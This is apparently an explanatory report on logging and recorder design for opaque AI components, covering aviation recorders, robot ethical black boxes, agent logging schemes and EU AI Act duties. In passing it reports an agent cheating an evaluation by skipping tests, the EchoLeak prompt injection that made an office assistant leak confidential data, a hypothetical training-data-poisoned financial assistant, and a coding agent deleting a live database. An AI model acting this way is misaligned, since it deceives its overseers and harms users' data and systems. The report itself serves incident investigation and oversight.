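# Making opaque AI components traceable: flight-recorder logging and indirect validation

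## What a flight recorder for an AI component is

A flight recorder for an AI component is software, or sometimes a physical device, that stores what a machine-learning component of a larger system received, what it produced and what happened as a result, so that people can reconstruct a failure. The idea comes from aviation. Engineers want one because they often build systems around components whose computation is too complex for anyone to follow or whose supplier keeps it secret.

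*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) points out that "black box" can mean either a recording device, like those in planes, trains and cars, or a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose way of turning one into the other is not. To avoid confusion, this report uses separate terms. An *opaque component* is a machine-learning part of a larger system whose internal workings its user cannot inspect or interpret. A *recorder* is the device or software that captures what an opaque component received, did and caused, and the *record* is the data it stores. *Traceability* is the ability to follow a result back to the inputs, model version, settings and steps that produced it.

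### The IEEE recommendation

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (first edition, 2019), a set of recommendations from the engineers' professional association, has a short entry on opaque software components. It starts from the premise that developers regularly build with software they do not fully understand, that deep learning is a growing source of such software, and that for the foreseeable future developers will probably be unable to guarantee that their systems work as intended. Engineers should still try to predict what a system will do, but the entry acknowledges that much of the work may have to be done after the fact. Algorithmic traceability, which IEEE likens to a flight data recorder, can give insight into the computations behind questionable or dangerous behaviour. Where the process remains opaque despite this, engineers should seek "indirect means of validating results and detecting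 harms".

For a large neural network, a recorder can do slightly less than the first measure describes. A full trace of the arithmetic behind one output would run to billions of operations, and an investigator would still not know from it why the output was wrong. This makes the second measure, *indirect validation*, more important. It means judging from behaviour and outcomes whether results are right or harmful, without inspecting the internals. The entry gives no method for either measure. The same document's principle of *Transparency* adds only that accident investigators need secure storage of sensor and internal-state data.

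Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 referral letters a day to a model that runs on a supplier's computers. The model scores each letter's urgency from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The hospital cannot see the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and the supplier may update the model. One day the model scores an urgent letter as routine, and the patient is harmed by the delay. Any investigation of that letter depends largely on what someone chose to store before knowing it would be needed.

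### What makes aircraft recorders useful

Investigators know in advance what an aircraft recorder will contain. Newly built aircraft must monitor at least 88 parameters, including time, altitude, airspeed and heading, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. Developing that list took decades and a number of crashes. The American rules of 1957 required only five parameters, according to *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006). Over the next thirty years, accident investigators kept asking for better recorders, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, repeatedly declined because of the cost.

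Two fatal Boeing 737 accidents, in 1991 and 1994, led the board to press for data on the crew's control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces. A 1997 rule required both, which lets investigators distinguish what the pilots commanded from what the aircraft did. The hospital similarly needs to record the letter that went in, the score that came out, and what its own booking system then did with the score.

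The data also has to survive the accident. Early recorders sat in the cockpit area or the main wheel well, where fire and impact destroyed or badly damaged the recording. In the 1960s the FAA moved them towards the tail and raised the shock test from 100 g to 1,000 g. The NTSB now says recorders can withstand 3,400 g, half an hour at 1,100 °C, and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet.

A third strength is that the crew neither writes the record nor chooses what goes into it. This independence is incomplete even in aviation, because the recorder normally draws its power from the aircraft. When Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing all 229 people on board, both recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before impact. Grossi places the crash in a long history of investigations hampered by lost power. In a recommendation letter to the FAA, the NTSB also discussed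 the need to protect recorders against deliberate or accidental deactivation. Recorders also don't capture everything that happens in the cockpit. The NTSB has long wanted cockpit cameras, but according to its *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*, the FAA has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost.

Finally, investigators have a right to the data. After an accident in the United States, both recorders go immediately to the board's headquarters. In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 gives the investigator in charge immediate access to the flight recorders and control of them. It also gives free access to relevant records held by the operator or manufacturer, regardless of confidentiality duties.

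### What an AI recorder lacks

By default, the hospital keeps none of these records. No list as authoritative as the 88 parameters specifies what it should keep, although a draft standard exists for robots and some laws now require logs.

The evidence also does not survive on its own. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in AI incidents by how fast it decays. Among the fastest to decay is the *assembled context*, which is everything placed before a language model for one call: instructions, user text, retrieved documents and tool results. It usually disappears with the request unless software saves it. A supplier may also update or retire the model without notice, and then the system under investigation no longer exists in the form that did the harm.

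The hospital also needs to keep its records for longer. An aircraft recorder keeps about 25 hours of data and overwrites anything older, which is normally enough because people notice a crash quickly. Harm from a delayed appointment may take six weeks to show up, and by then the hospital will have sent another 84,000 letters.

The logs are not independent because they come from whoever runs the software, here the hospital and the supplier, and both have a stake in the outcome. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list logging practices that suppress useful traces as one way to frustrate an investigation. They also find no standard mechanism for model suppliers to disclose evidence, so an outsider's access to the data depends on the supplier's cooperation rather than on a right.

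Rules and engineering could close much of that gap, but another difference would remain. Aerodynamics is well understood, so an engineer who has the airspeed, attitude and control positions can work out how the aircraft should have responded. There is no comparable theory for working out what score a neural network should return for a referral letter, so even a perfect record would not explain how the network got from the letter to the score.

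### The ethical black box

The best-known attempt to apply the aviation model to intelligent machines comes from robotics. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status data. In a blog post on the paper, *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) wrote that every robot should carry such a recorder as standard. Winfield and Jirotka argue that investigators cannot properly establish how and why a robot caused an accident without a recorder. Nobody can settle who was responsible without knowing this, and the public is unlikely to trust the machines if they lack this kind of transparency.

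*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) expands the case for a recorder. A footnote explains the adjective "ethical": "Because it would be unethical not to have one." Factory robots mostly work inside safety cages, with trained operators. Robots in homes, schools and hospitals work among untrained people, including children and the frail, so accidents should be more common there. The paper argues that, at present, a family whose relative was harmed would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong.

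They invent an accident to show what a recorder would add. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and the care robot that should have called for help wanders around the flat. Investigators ask the three standard questions of accident work: what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The recorder's data shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty readings, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The data contains no entry for the fall. Investigators learn the probable cause of the faulty readings by interviewing the cleaner, who wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Their first recommendation is a backup communications link.

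So the recorder's data narrowed the question, and a witness answered it. Recorder data plays a similar role in aviation, where the NTSB describes it as one of many tools. The robotics group later staged mock accidents to try out the procedure. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, while other volunteers interviewed witnesses and studied the recorder's data alongside the testimony. Exercises like this can show that the procedure is workable, but not how often a recorder would settle a real dispute involving lawyers and a reluctant manufacturer.

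By 2021, Winfield was describing the proposal as one for all "robots (and AIs)", in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2*. A data log is good at exposing ordinary faults like those in Rose's robot, which had a dropped connection and damaged sensors. A wrong decision by a component that is working properly is harder to expose. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder also store the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the module that reasons about ethics, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That seems plausible where the states are readable, for instance a list of rules and the options each one excluded. The internal states of a neural network are long lists of numbers, so storing them preserves evidence for a specialist but does not explain the decision.

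The papers also differ somewhat on what the recorder is for. The 2017 paper ties it to accountability and responsibility. The 2020 paper follows aviation in separating safety investigation from blame, arguing that staff speak more openly when nobody can use their evidence to discipline them. European air law likewise normally limits the use of flight data to safety investigation, airworthiness and maintenance, with exceptions. In the hospital's case, the safety team and the patient's lawyer may both want the record, and a supplier concerned that the lawyer could use it has a reason to log less.

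### Record, explanation and audit

Suppose the hospital did record the letter as sent, the time, the model version the supplier reported, the score, and the appointment that followed. This record establishes what happened, and sometimes that is enough. For example, it might show that the scanning software dropped the second page of the letter, so the model never saw the urgent part.

If the model did receive the whole letter, people will ask why it computed a low score. The answer is an *explanation*. For example, a reassuring phrase in the opening line may have outweighed a symptom mentioned further down. Interpretability research has techniques for producing explanations, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that researchers usually design them to explain a model's behaviour or individual predictions in general settings, not to reconstruct one past incident from preserved evidence.

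An *audit* is a check on whether the result, or the whole arrangement, was acceptable. It might examine whether the model misses more urgent letters than the nurses who used to sort them, or whether a person should have checked the low scores. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "auditing" only for scrutiny before deployment, but the question of acceptability arises again after every failure, and the record then helps answer it.

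A record, an explanation and an audit can each exist without the others. Clinicians could properly audit the model without an explanation by re-reading a sample of letters and counting its mistakes. An explanation without a record is riskier, because it may concern a version of the model that never scored the letter. A supplier's complete logs show what its model did, but they are not evidence that it was fit for the job.

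### Who can see what

How far an investigator gets with any of these depends on access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide into three levels. *White-box access* means having the model's weights and training data, and the configuration and process that produced it. Usually only the model's owner has this. *Grey-box access* means having the deployment logs and settings, including the instructions given to the model and any document store it draws on, but not the weights or training data. Organisations that use someone else's model normally have this level of access. It is the most common level in practice, and the one at which people most often first detect an incident. *Black-box access* means having only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. Regulators and outside response teams typically start with this.

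The levels describe what a person has access to, whatever their role, and real cases fit them imperfectly. The hospital has limited grey-box access. It can see its own letters, settings and logs, but not what happens on the supplier's computers before the score comes back. The supplier has white-box access if it trained the model itself, but may be in much the same position as the hospital if it built its service on another company's model.

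Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how much each level can establish. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in the training data, a finding Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as high confidence. The firm can show that its policy checks ran as configured and that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which earns medium confidence. The regulator, working with a substitute model, can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs. By then the provider has updated the model, and the regulator's conclusion is graded low confidence. These grades are judgements about an invented case, and nobody has measured them.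 Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that even white-box techniques are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

The ordering is still plausible, but it is awkward for the hospital because the supplier has the weights and training data, which often explain the most and last the longest. The evidence the hospital can reach mostly disappears early or changes. The hospital can save the letter, the settings and the score as they cross its side of the connection, but it has to do so for all 2,000 letters because nobody knows at the time which one will matter.

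## Choosing what to record

It is safer for the hospital to start with the questions an investigator will ask and work back to the data that would answer them than to log whatever its software can easily record. Even a big log may lack the one fact an investigator needs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of logging for *agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. One of its conclusions is that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

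### From questions to fields

Six questions come up in almost any investigation of an opaque component:

- What did the component receive?
- Which version of it ran?
- What did it output?
- What did the surrounding software do with the output?
- Who authorised that?
- What changed in the world as a result?

To decide which fields a question requires, it helps to list the explanations that would look the same from outside, and then store whatever distinguishes them. Suppose an urgent letter comes back with a score of 2. The scanning software may have dropped a page, a member of staff may have edited the instructions sent to the model with each letter, or the supplier may have changed the model overnight. It's also possible that the model answered correctly and the hospital's own software misread the answer. To tell these apart, an investigator needs both the scanned image and the text the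 hospital sent, the instructions in force that day, the model version, and the model's reply exactly as it arrived.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) apply much the same method to agents. They sort possible causes into system factors, such as flawed training data or a badly written standing instruction; contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a web page containing malicious text; and cognitive errors, meaning observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They stress that "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind. They then ask what information would help an investigator confirm or rule out each kind of cause.

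The fields need to hold content, not just a note that something happened. Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, a log with only timestamps and a status does not count as recording inputs and results. An agent's identity does not count as permission information unless the log also holds the permission that allowed the action. A line reading "letter scored, 09:14, success" would fail on almost every question above.

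### Three lists of fields

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for the ethical black box, including a detailed list of what to record for a robot. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. Another is an index with the dates of the oldest and newest entries. The rest are operational records, with new entries replacing the oldest once the store is full.

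An operational record can hold readings from touch, infrared, temperature and motion sensors, camera frames, sound clips, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, battery level and Wi-Fi status. For each motor, it can hold the controller's target position and the actual position. A decision field holds a numeric code and a reason. In the worked example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor values about every two seconds, camera frames about every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occur.

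Much of this would help an investigator. The pair of motor values separates what the controller commanded from what the robot did, as the 1997 aviation rule did for pilots and aircraft. The Wi-Fi field would have recorded the dropped connection in Rose's care robot. But apart from housekeeping such as times and a checksum, every field in the operational record is optional, and so is the robot's version number. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft and store almost nothing useful. The decision field is also meant to include the controller's reason, but a neural network generally has none to give, so the draft lets the reason stay blank.

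Ezell and colleagues' list, written for agents built on language models, has three parts. *Activity logs* hold the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, outside material such as web pages, and the model's responses and actions. They also cover the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and carries out its requests. This code can cause failures by itself; for example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding never passed it all the error messages.

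*System documentation* covers the exact version, settings such as the temperature (how random the output is) and the random seed, and change logs for the training data, learning methods and surrounding code. *Tool information* covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent gained access to it, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Activity logs can miss some of this. For example, browser snapshots may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

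Not all of this information needs to be public. Ezell and colleagues propose including the version, non-sensitive settings and redacted logs in the incident report, and having developers and deployers keep the full logs for investigators who ask. They illustrate the limits of public information with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders still cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, two failures that probably need different fixes.

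Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, organise everything around a single event, which is one action by an agent. Each event has eight fields:

1. Intent: the tool and arguments that the model proposed.
2. Policy evaluation: which automatic checks ran, their verdicts and the policy version.
3. Human approval: who approved the action, what the approver saw, and when.
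4. Execution: the exact command that ran.
5. Effects: the returned value, the change of state, or the error.
6. Context provenance: the retrieved sources, the earlier tool outputs behind the action, and whether it ran in a test or live environment.
7. Code provenance: hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and packages. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change.
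8. Delegation provenance: which other agent asked for the action, with what authority, and where to find the request in that agent's log.

One of their motivating cases is a coding agent that deleted a live database. After such an incident, people need to know which command ran, which check evaluated it and whether a person approved it, and the list has a field for each. Separate fields also make the answers easier to find. In one test, they planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for a particular safety check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned only the relevant one. A text search for a delegated action returned 13 matches, of which one was relevant.

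The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature product. Their test therefore supports having separate fields, but not necessarily these eight. The structured log takes little extra space, at 476 bytes per event compared with 272 for the plain log. At 2,000 letters a day, it would take up just under a megabyte daily, not counting the letters themselves.

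The lists differ most on versions, authority and effects:

| Question | Winfield and colleagues (robots) | Ezell and colleagues | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it receive? | Sensor readings, images, sound, commands | Standing instructions, user's request, outside material | Retrieved sources and earlier tool outputs |
| Which version ran? | Robot version, optional | Model and system version, settings, change logs | Hashes of the agent's code and tools |
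| What did it output? | Decision code, optional reason, text reply | Reasoning, responses and actions | Proposed tool and arguments |
| What happened to the output? | Demanded and actual motor positions | Scaffolding logs and tool calls | Check verdicts and the command that ran |
| Who authorised it? | Contact for a responsible person only | How the agent gained access to each tool | Approver, what the approver saw, delegation |
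| What changed? | Only what later sensor readings pick up | Tool state before, during and after | Returned value, change of state or error |

The eight-field event is the strongest on authority but the weakest on the model itself. As defined, it has no field for the full assembled context or the model version. An investigator could establish what the agent did and on whose authority, but could not send the same request to the same model again. The sample record in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) would help because it names the model, the version of its instructions, the passages it retrieved, and the chain of people and systems that passed authority to the agent.

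Authority also changes over time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood when the agent made the call, not just the final access token. In the hospital, the rule that let software book appointments in March may have changed by May, when someone asks about it.

### What disappears first

Some of this evidence will still exist after an incident, and some will not. Investigators of ordinary computer crime have a standard rule for this, which is to collect whatever decays fastest first, so memory comes before disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the rule to AI systems with nine layers, from the most to the least short-lived:

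| Layer | Evidence | Chances of recovering it later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate values on the processor chips | Very poor; usually needs instruments in place beforehand |
| 2 | Assembled context | Good only if software logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Good only if capture was already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and agent software | Possible in principle, but tools for reading it are immature |
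| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | Usually good, if anyone switched logging on |
| 6 | The document store from which the model retrieves text | Good, but the contents change, so a copy shows one moment |
| 7 | Stored traces of an agent's actions, and its memory | Good where the software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights and checkpoints | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of how the model was made | Good for the original developer, often nobody else |

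This order is most useful to the people who design the recorder. Investigators ordinarily use such an order to decide what to seize first, but they would arrive too late for the top of this list. The chips may overwrite the model's intermediate values before a request ends, and the assembled context rarely outlasts the request, while the harm may take weeks to appear. The recorder therefore has to capture anything an investigator will need from the first four layers while the component is running.

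This does not mean capturing all four. The hospital can't access the first, which would mean little to anyone without the model's weights. The assembled context is a much better choice because it is mostly text and the hospital already has most of it. The hospital may be missing any instructions the supplier adds before the letter reaches the model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for this ranking but do not measure how fast anything decays. The middle of the order probably depends on the system. For example, a document store that staff edit every hour may change long before the software deletes a log that it keeps for a month.

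### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The lists so far describe what someone might record. IEEE's standard on transparency grades how much an accident investigator should get. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which has a scale from 0 (nothing) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In their abridged version for robots, the levels for investigators build on one another:

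1. A device captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back.
2. A time-stamped log holds sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs.
3. The log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools to help visualise the log.

The final text appeared in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard keeps five levels for each group. According to the same page, a basic recorder is not enough because investigators could learn from the simple event recorders in driverless cars what went wrong, but not why.

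The standard is less demanding than the scale suggests. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for one of the five groups, and the drafters warn that calling a system "compliant" without giving the levels would be misleading. The draft also does not specify the recorder in detail. At the time, no standard existed for robot recorders in general, so level 3 required most designers to follow a standard that had not yet been written. The 2022 draft, with its sensor and decision fields, was an attempt to fill that gap.

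Designers are supposed to pick a level by assessing the risk. In one worked example, a fictional company planning a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A model that ranks patients by urgency is much riskier, so the same reasoning seems to put it at level 4 or above. But level 4 requires reasons, and the drafters note that even a robot's designers would need access to internal processes that its normal programming interface does not expose. An opaque component may have no readable reasons, and the closest substitute is the text that some models write before giving an answer.

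### Whether to keep reasoning text

*Reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. Recorder designers disagree about whether to store it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately record the action that the model proposed but not the reasoning text that led to it. They argue that this text varies between suppliers and model versions, which makes it an unstable basis for a record. They also cite privacy and intellectual property, and note that a supplier's contract may forbid customers from logging the text.

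Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep an agent's reasoning text. In their scheme, it is one of the few kinds of information relevant to all three groups of causes, because an investigator may find a false assumption or an explicit plan in it. They cite an OpenAI agent that cheated in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code, a strategy that was evident in its reasoning text. Others would also keep the plans an agent considered and rejected. Ezell and colleagues accept that reasoning text does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

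Evidence supports the privacy objection. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests of whether models reveal protected records about other people. The protected information appeared in the reasoning text but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. For one small model, Qwen3 8B, turning reasoning on reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Instructing models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

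*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes a similar effect in agents that combine information from several tools. With reasoning on, the leakage rate in final answers fell by eight percentage points, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning text. Logs that include this text therefore contain personal data that the answers do not.

How much this privacy objection matters depends on the system. The hospital has to store the referral letter anyway, and the reasoning text is unlikely to contain much that is more private, although it might include a guess at a diagnosis that the letter does not mention. The objection is stronger for an agent that reads a thousand people's files to answer one question. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies the concern to the whole log, since a complete log is an attractive target for thieves. It suggests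 encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long data are kept.

The argument from instability seems weaker. Instability is a good reason not to compare reasoning text across models or years, but someone investigating one letter only needs the text for that letter.

The contractual problem is harder to get around, and suppliers often use technical means to keep customers from reading the full reasoning text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) explains that they hide or heavily summarise the text and give the customer an encrypted block to keep and send back with later requests. The hospital could store the block but would need the supplier's help to read it.

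Vispute and Kadam propose a compromise in which the agent fills in three short fields at each step: why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how that changes its plan. They argue that logs of actions cannot replace these fields. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks the listener, the program that accepts incoming connections. The log would show the same action whether the agent planned to test every layer from the top down or had spotted a telltale code in the error message.

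These fields are still the agent's own account, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent may produce a plausible story after the fact. They therefore add separate software that intercepts the agent's tool calls, so that someone can compare the account with what happened. This comparison could catch an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn, but it could not show that a stated reason was the real one. Testing across different kinds of work was still under way when they published.

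On balance, it seems better to keep reasoning text wherever the supplier exposes it and the contract allows it. It should be encrypted, with tighter access than the rest of the record, and investigators should treat it as a source of leads. It cannot replace the proposed action and the action that ran, which should be recorded whether or not the reasoning text is kept.

### A complete record for one letter

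Here is what the hospital might store for the letter that went wrong. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Record 48213, letter R-7706, with links to the scanning and booking entries |
| Times (hospital clock) | 3 March 2026: scanned 09:14:02, sent 09:14:07, reply 09:14:09, booked 09:14:10 |
| Original | Image of both pages, with hash |
| Text sent | Full text from both pages, with hash |
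| Instructions sent | Full text of triage instructions, version 7 |
| Other context sent | None |
| Model | Name and version, as the supplier reported them with the reply |
| Settings | Temperature 0; seed unavailable |
| Hospital software | Versions of the scanning, triage and booking programs |
| Reply as received | "Urgency 2. Routine follow-up. No warning signs." |
| Reasoning text | Not available; encrypted block kept |
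| Score as read by the triage program | 2 |
| Errors and retries | First request, at 09:14:03, timed out without a reply; second succeeded |
| Rule in force | Booking policy 4: scores of 1 to 3 go straight to booking, 4 and 5 go to a nurse |
| Authority | Policy 4: clinical director, 2 February 2026. Triage program's account has permission to create appointments |
| Human review | None; not necessary under policy 4 |
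| Action requested | Routine appointment, next free slot |
| Action carried out | Appointment for 14 April; confirmation from booking system |
| State before and after | Before: no appointment. After: routine, 14 April |
| Later events | 9 April: emergency admission (entry of 10 April) |

The identifiers are easy to overlook, but they link the other recorded items. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that ties each tool call to a session, a plan and a permission token. Investigators can then find, for example, which calls in a session used a certain permission after the plan changed. Here, the identifiers link the score to the scan before it and the appointment after it, which may be stored in different systems.

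With this record, an investigator can establish that the hospital sent both pages, including the urgent symptom on the second. The record also shows that the model's reply meant "routine", the booking program followed the policy, and no person looked at the letter. These findings point to faults in the model's score and in the policy, which let low scores through unchecked. The investigator still cannot explain the score or confirm the model version, which the supplier reported. The supplier may also have added instructions that the hospital never saw.

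Suppose instead that the hospital had stored only the text it sent and the score of 2. The investigator could tell from the text that the score was wrong, but most of the six questions would be hard or impossible to answer.

Without the scanned image, nobody would have anything to compare the stored text with. If the scanning software had dropped the second page, the text would look like a complete one-page letter. The instructions would be missing too, so nobody could rule out that someone had edited them carelessly the week before.

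The investigator could send the text to the model again. If the model returned a 4, the supplier might have changed it since March, or the same model might give different scores to the same letter. Without a record of the version and settings, the investigator could not tell which explanation was right.

Even the output would be uncertain, because the stored number came from the hospital's own program. If the model had treated 1 as the most urgent score, it might have replied "2, urgent", and the program would have stored the same 2.

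No one could show that the score caused the delay, either. Perhaps the booking system had no earlier slots, or a clerk moved the appointment. The investigator would not know whether a nurse should have checked the letter, or who had decided that a nurse didn't need to. The booking system might still hold the patient's current appointment, but after six weeks of changes, that may not be the one it made on 3 March.

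## Legal duties to record, keep and disclose

The hospital's record for that letter goes further than any law requires. Some laws require systems to produce logs, some require companies to keep them or report accidents, and some penalize withholding evidence from an injured person. Several of the most important laws have not taken effect yet.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its logging duties to *high-risk* systems. This legal category mainly covers AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, which include many medical devices. If the hospital is in the EU, its model would probably fall into the second group, because software that helps decide a patient's care is often a medical device.

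Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and by the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 12 gives these purposes but specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The supplier of a triage model has to work out from the purposes what to log, and it might conclude that a time, a letter number and a score are enough.

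Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months would be long enough for the delayed appointment, where the harm appeared after about six weeks, but perhaps not for a slow-growing tumour that went unexamined because of a low score. Authorities can demand the provider's logs if they give reasons, but the patient has no such right under these articles.

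Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The provider must tell the national authority once it establishes a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider. If the system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and the existing device rules cover the reporting of injuries to patients.

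The provider must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable, but it protects only evidence that still exists when someone notices the harm. In the hospital's case, the supplier would have had six weeks to replace the model lawfully.

A report filed on time may also contain little information about the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun associate Article 73 reports with grey-box access, which they expect to allow investigators only a partial reconstruction and a probable attribution.

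These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Incident reporting under Article 73 depends on the same classification, so in practice it is delayed too. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

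### The unfinished logging standard

The EU expects technical standards to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard for this purpose, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and is meant to be used with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu still lists it as a final draft. DIN, the German standards body, already gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, which suggests that publication is close.

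Adoption as a European standard will take longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first high-risk duties begin. A separate European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. Europe's standards bodies sent the May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their members for comment. Smith says both standards serve Article 12. Until they are final, a supplier designing a recorder has to guess how much detail will be enough.

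### Why automated cars record so few events

Car regulators have already written a list. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and let the driver stop watching the road until the system asks for help. A car with such a system must have a "data storage system for automated driving". Its main entries are:

- switching the system on or off, including when the driver overrides it;
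- a demand that the driver take over, with the reason;
- the system reducing or suppressing the driver's input;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder;
- a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop when the driver does not respond;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry has a code for the event, a reason where relevant, the date, and the time to the nearest second. The software version in use must also be identifiable. The list does not require camera images or a record of what the system detected.

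The list is short because the recorder is meant only to establish whether the person or the system was driving. A separate event data recorder, covered by UN Regulation 160, stores physical measurements such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash. Privacy is another reason, since a continuous log would show where people drive. EU law requires event data recorders to anonymise their data and keep it in a closed system. A short list is probably also easier for many countries and competing manufacturers to agree on.

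The drawback is that the record may establish that the system was in charge without helping anyone understand why it failed to brake. The newer global rules for automated driving, which a UN working party approved in draft in January 2026, would cover far more than motorway lane-keeping. They would also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems.

American investigators had much less to rely on in the late 2010s. Fortune (2018) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, was still working with industry on a standard for data from automated systems, and that only voluntary guidance applied. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board depended on Uber for data on how the car had been operating.

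### Benavides v. Tesla

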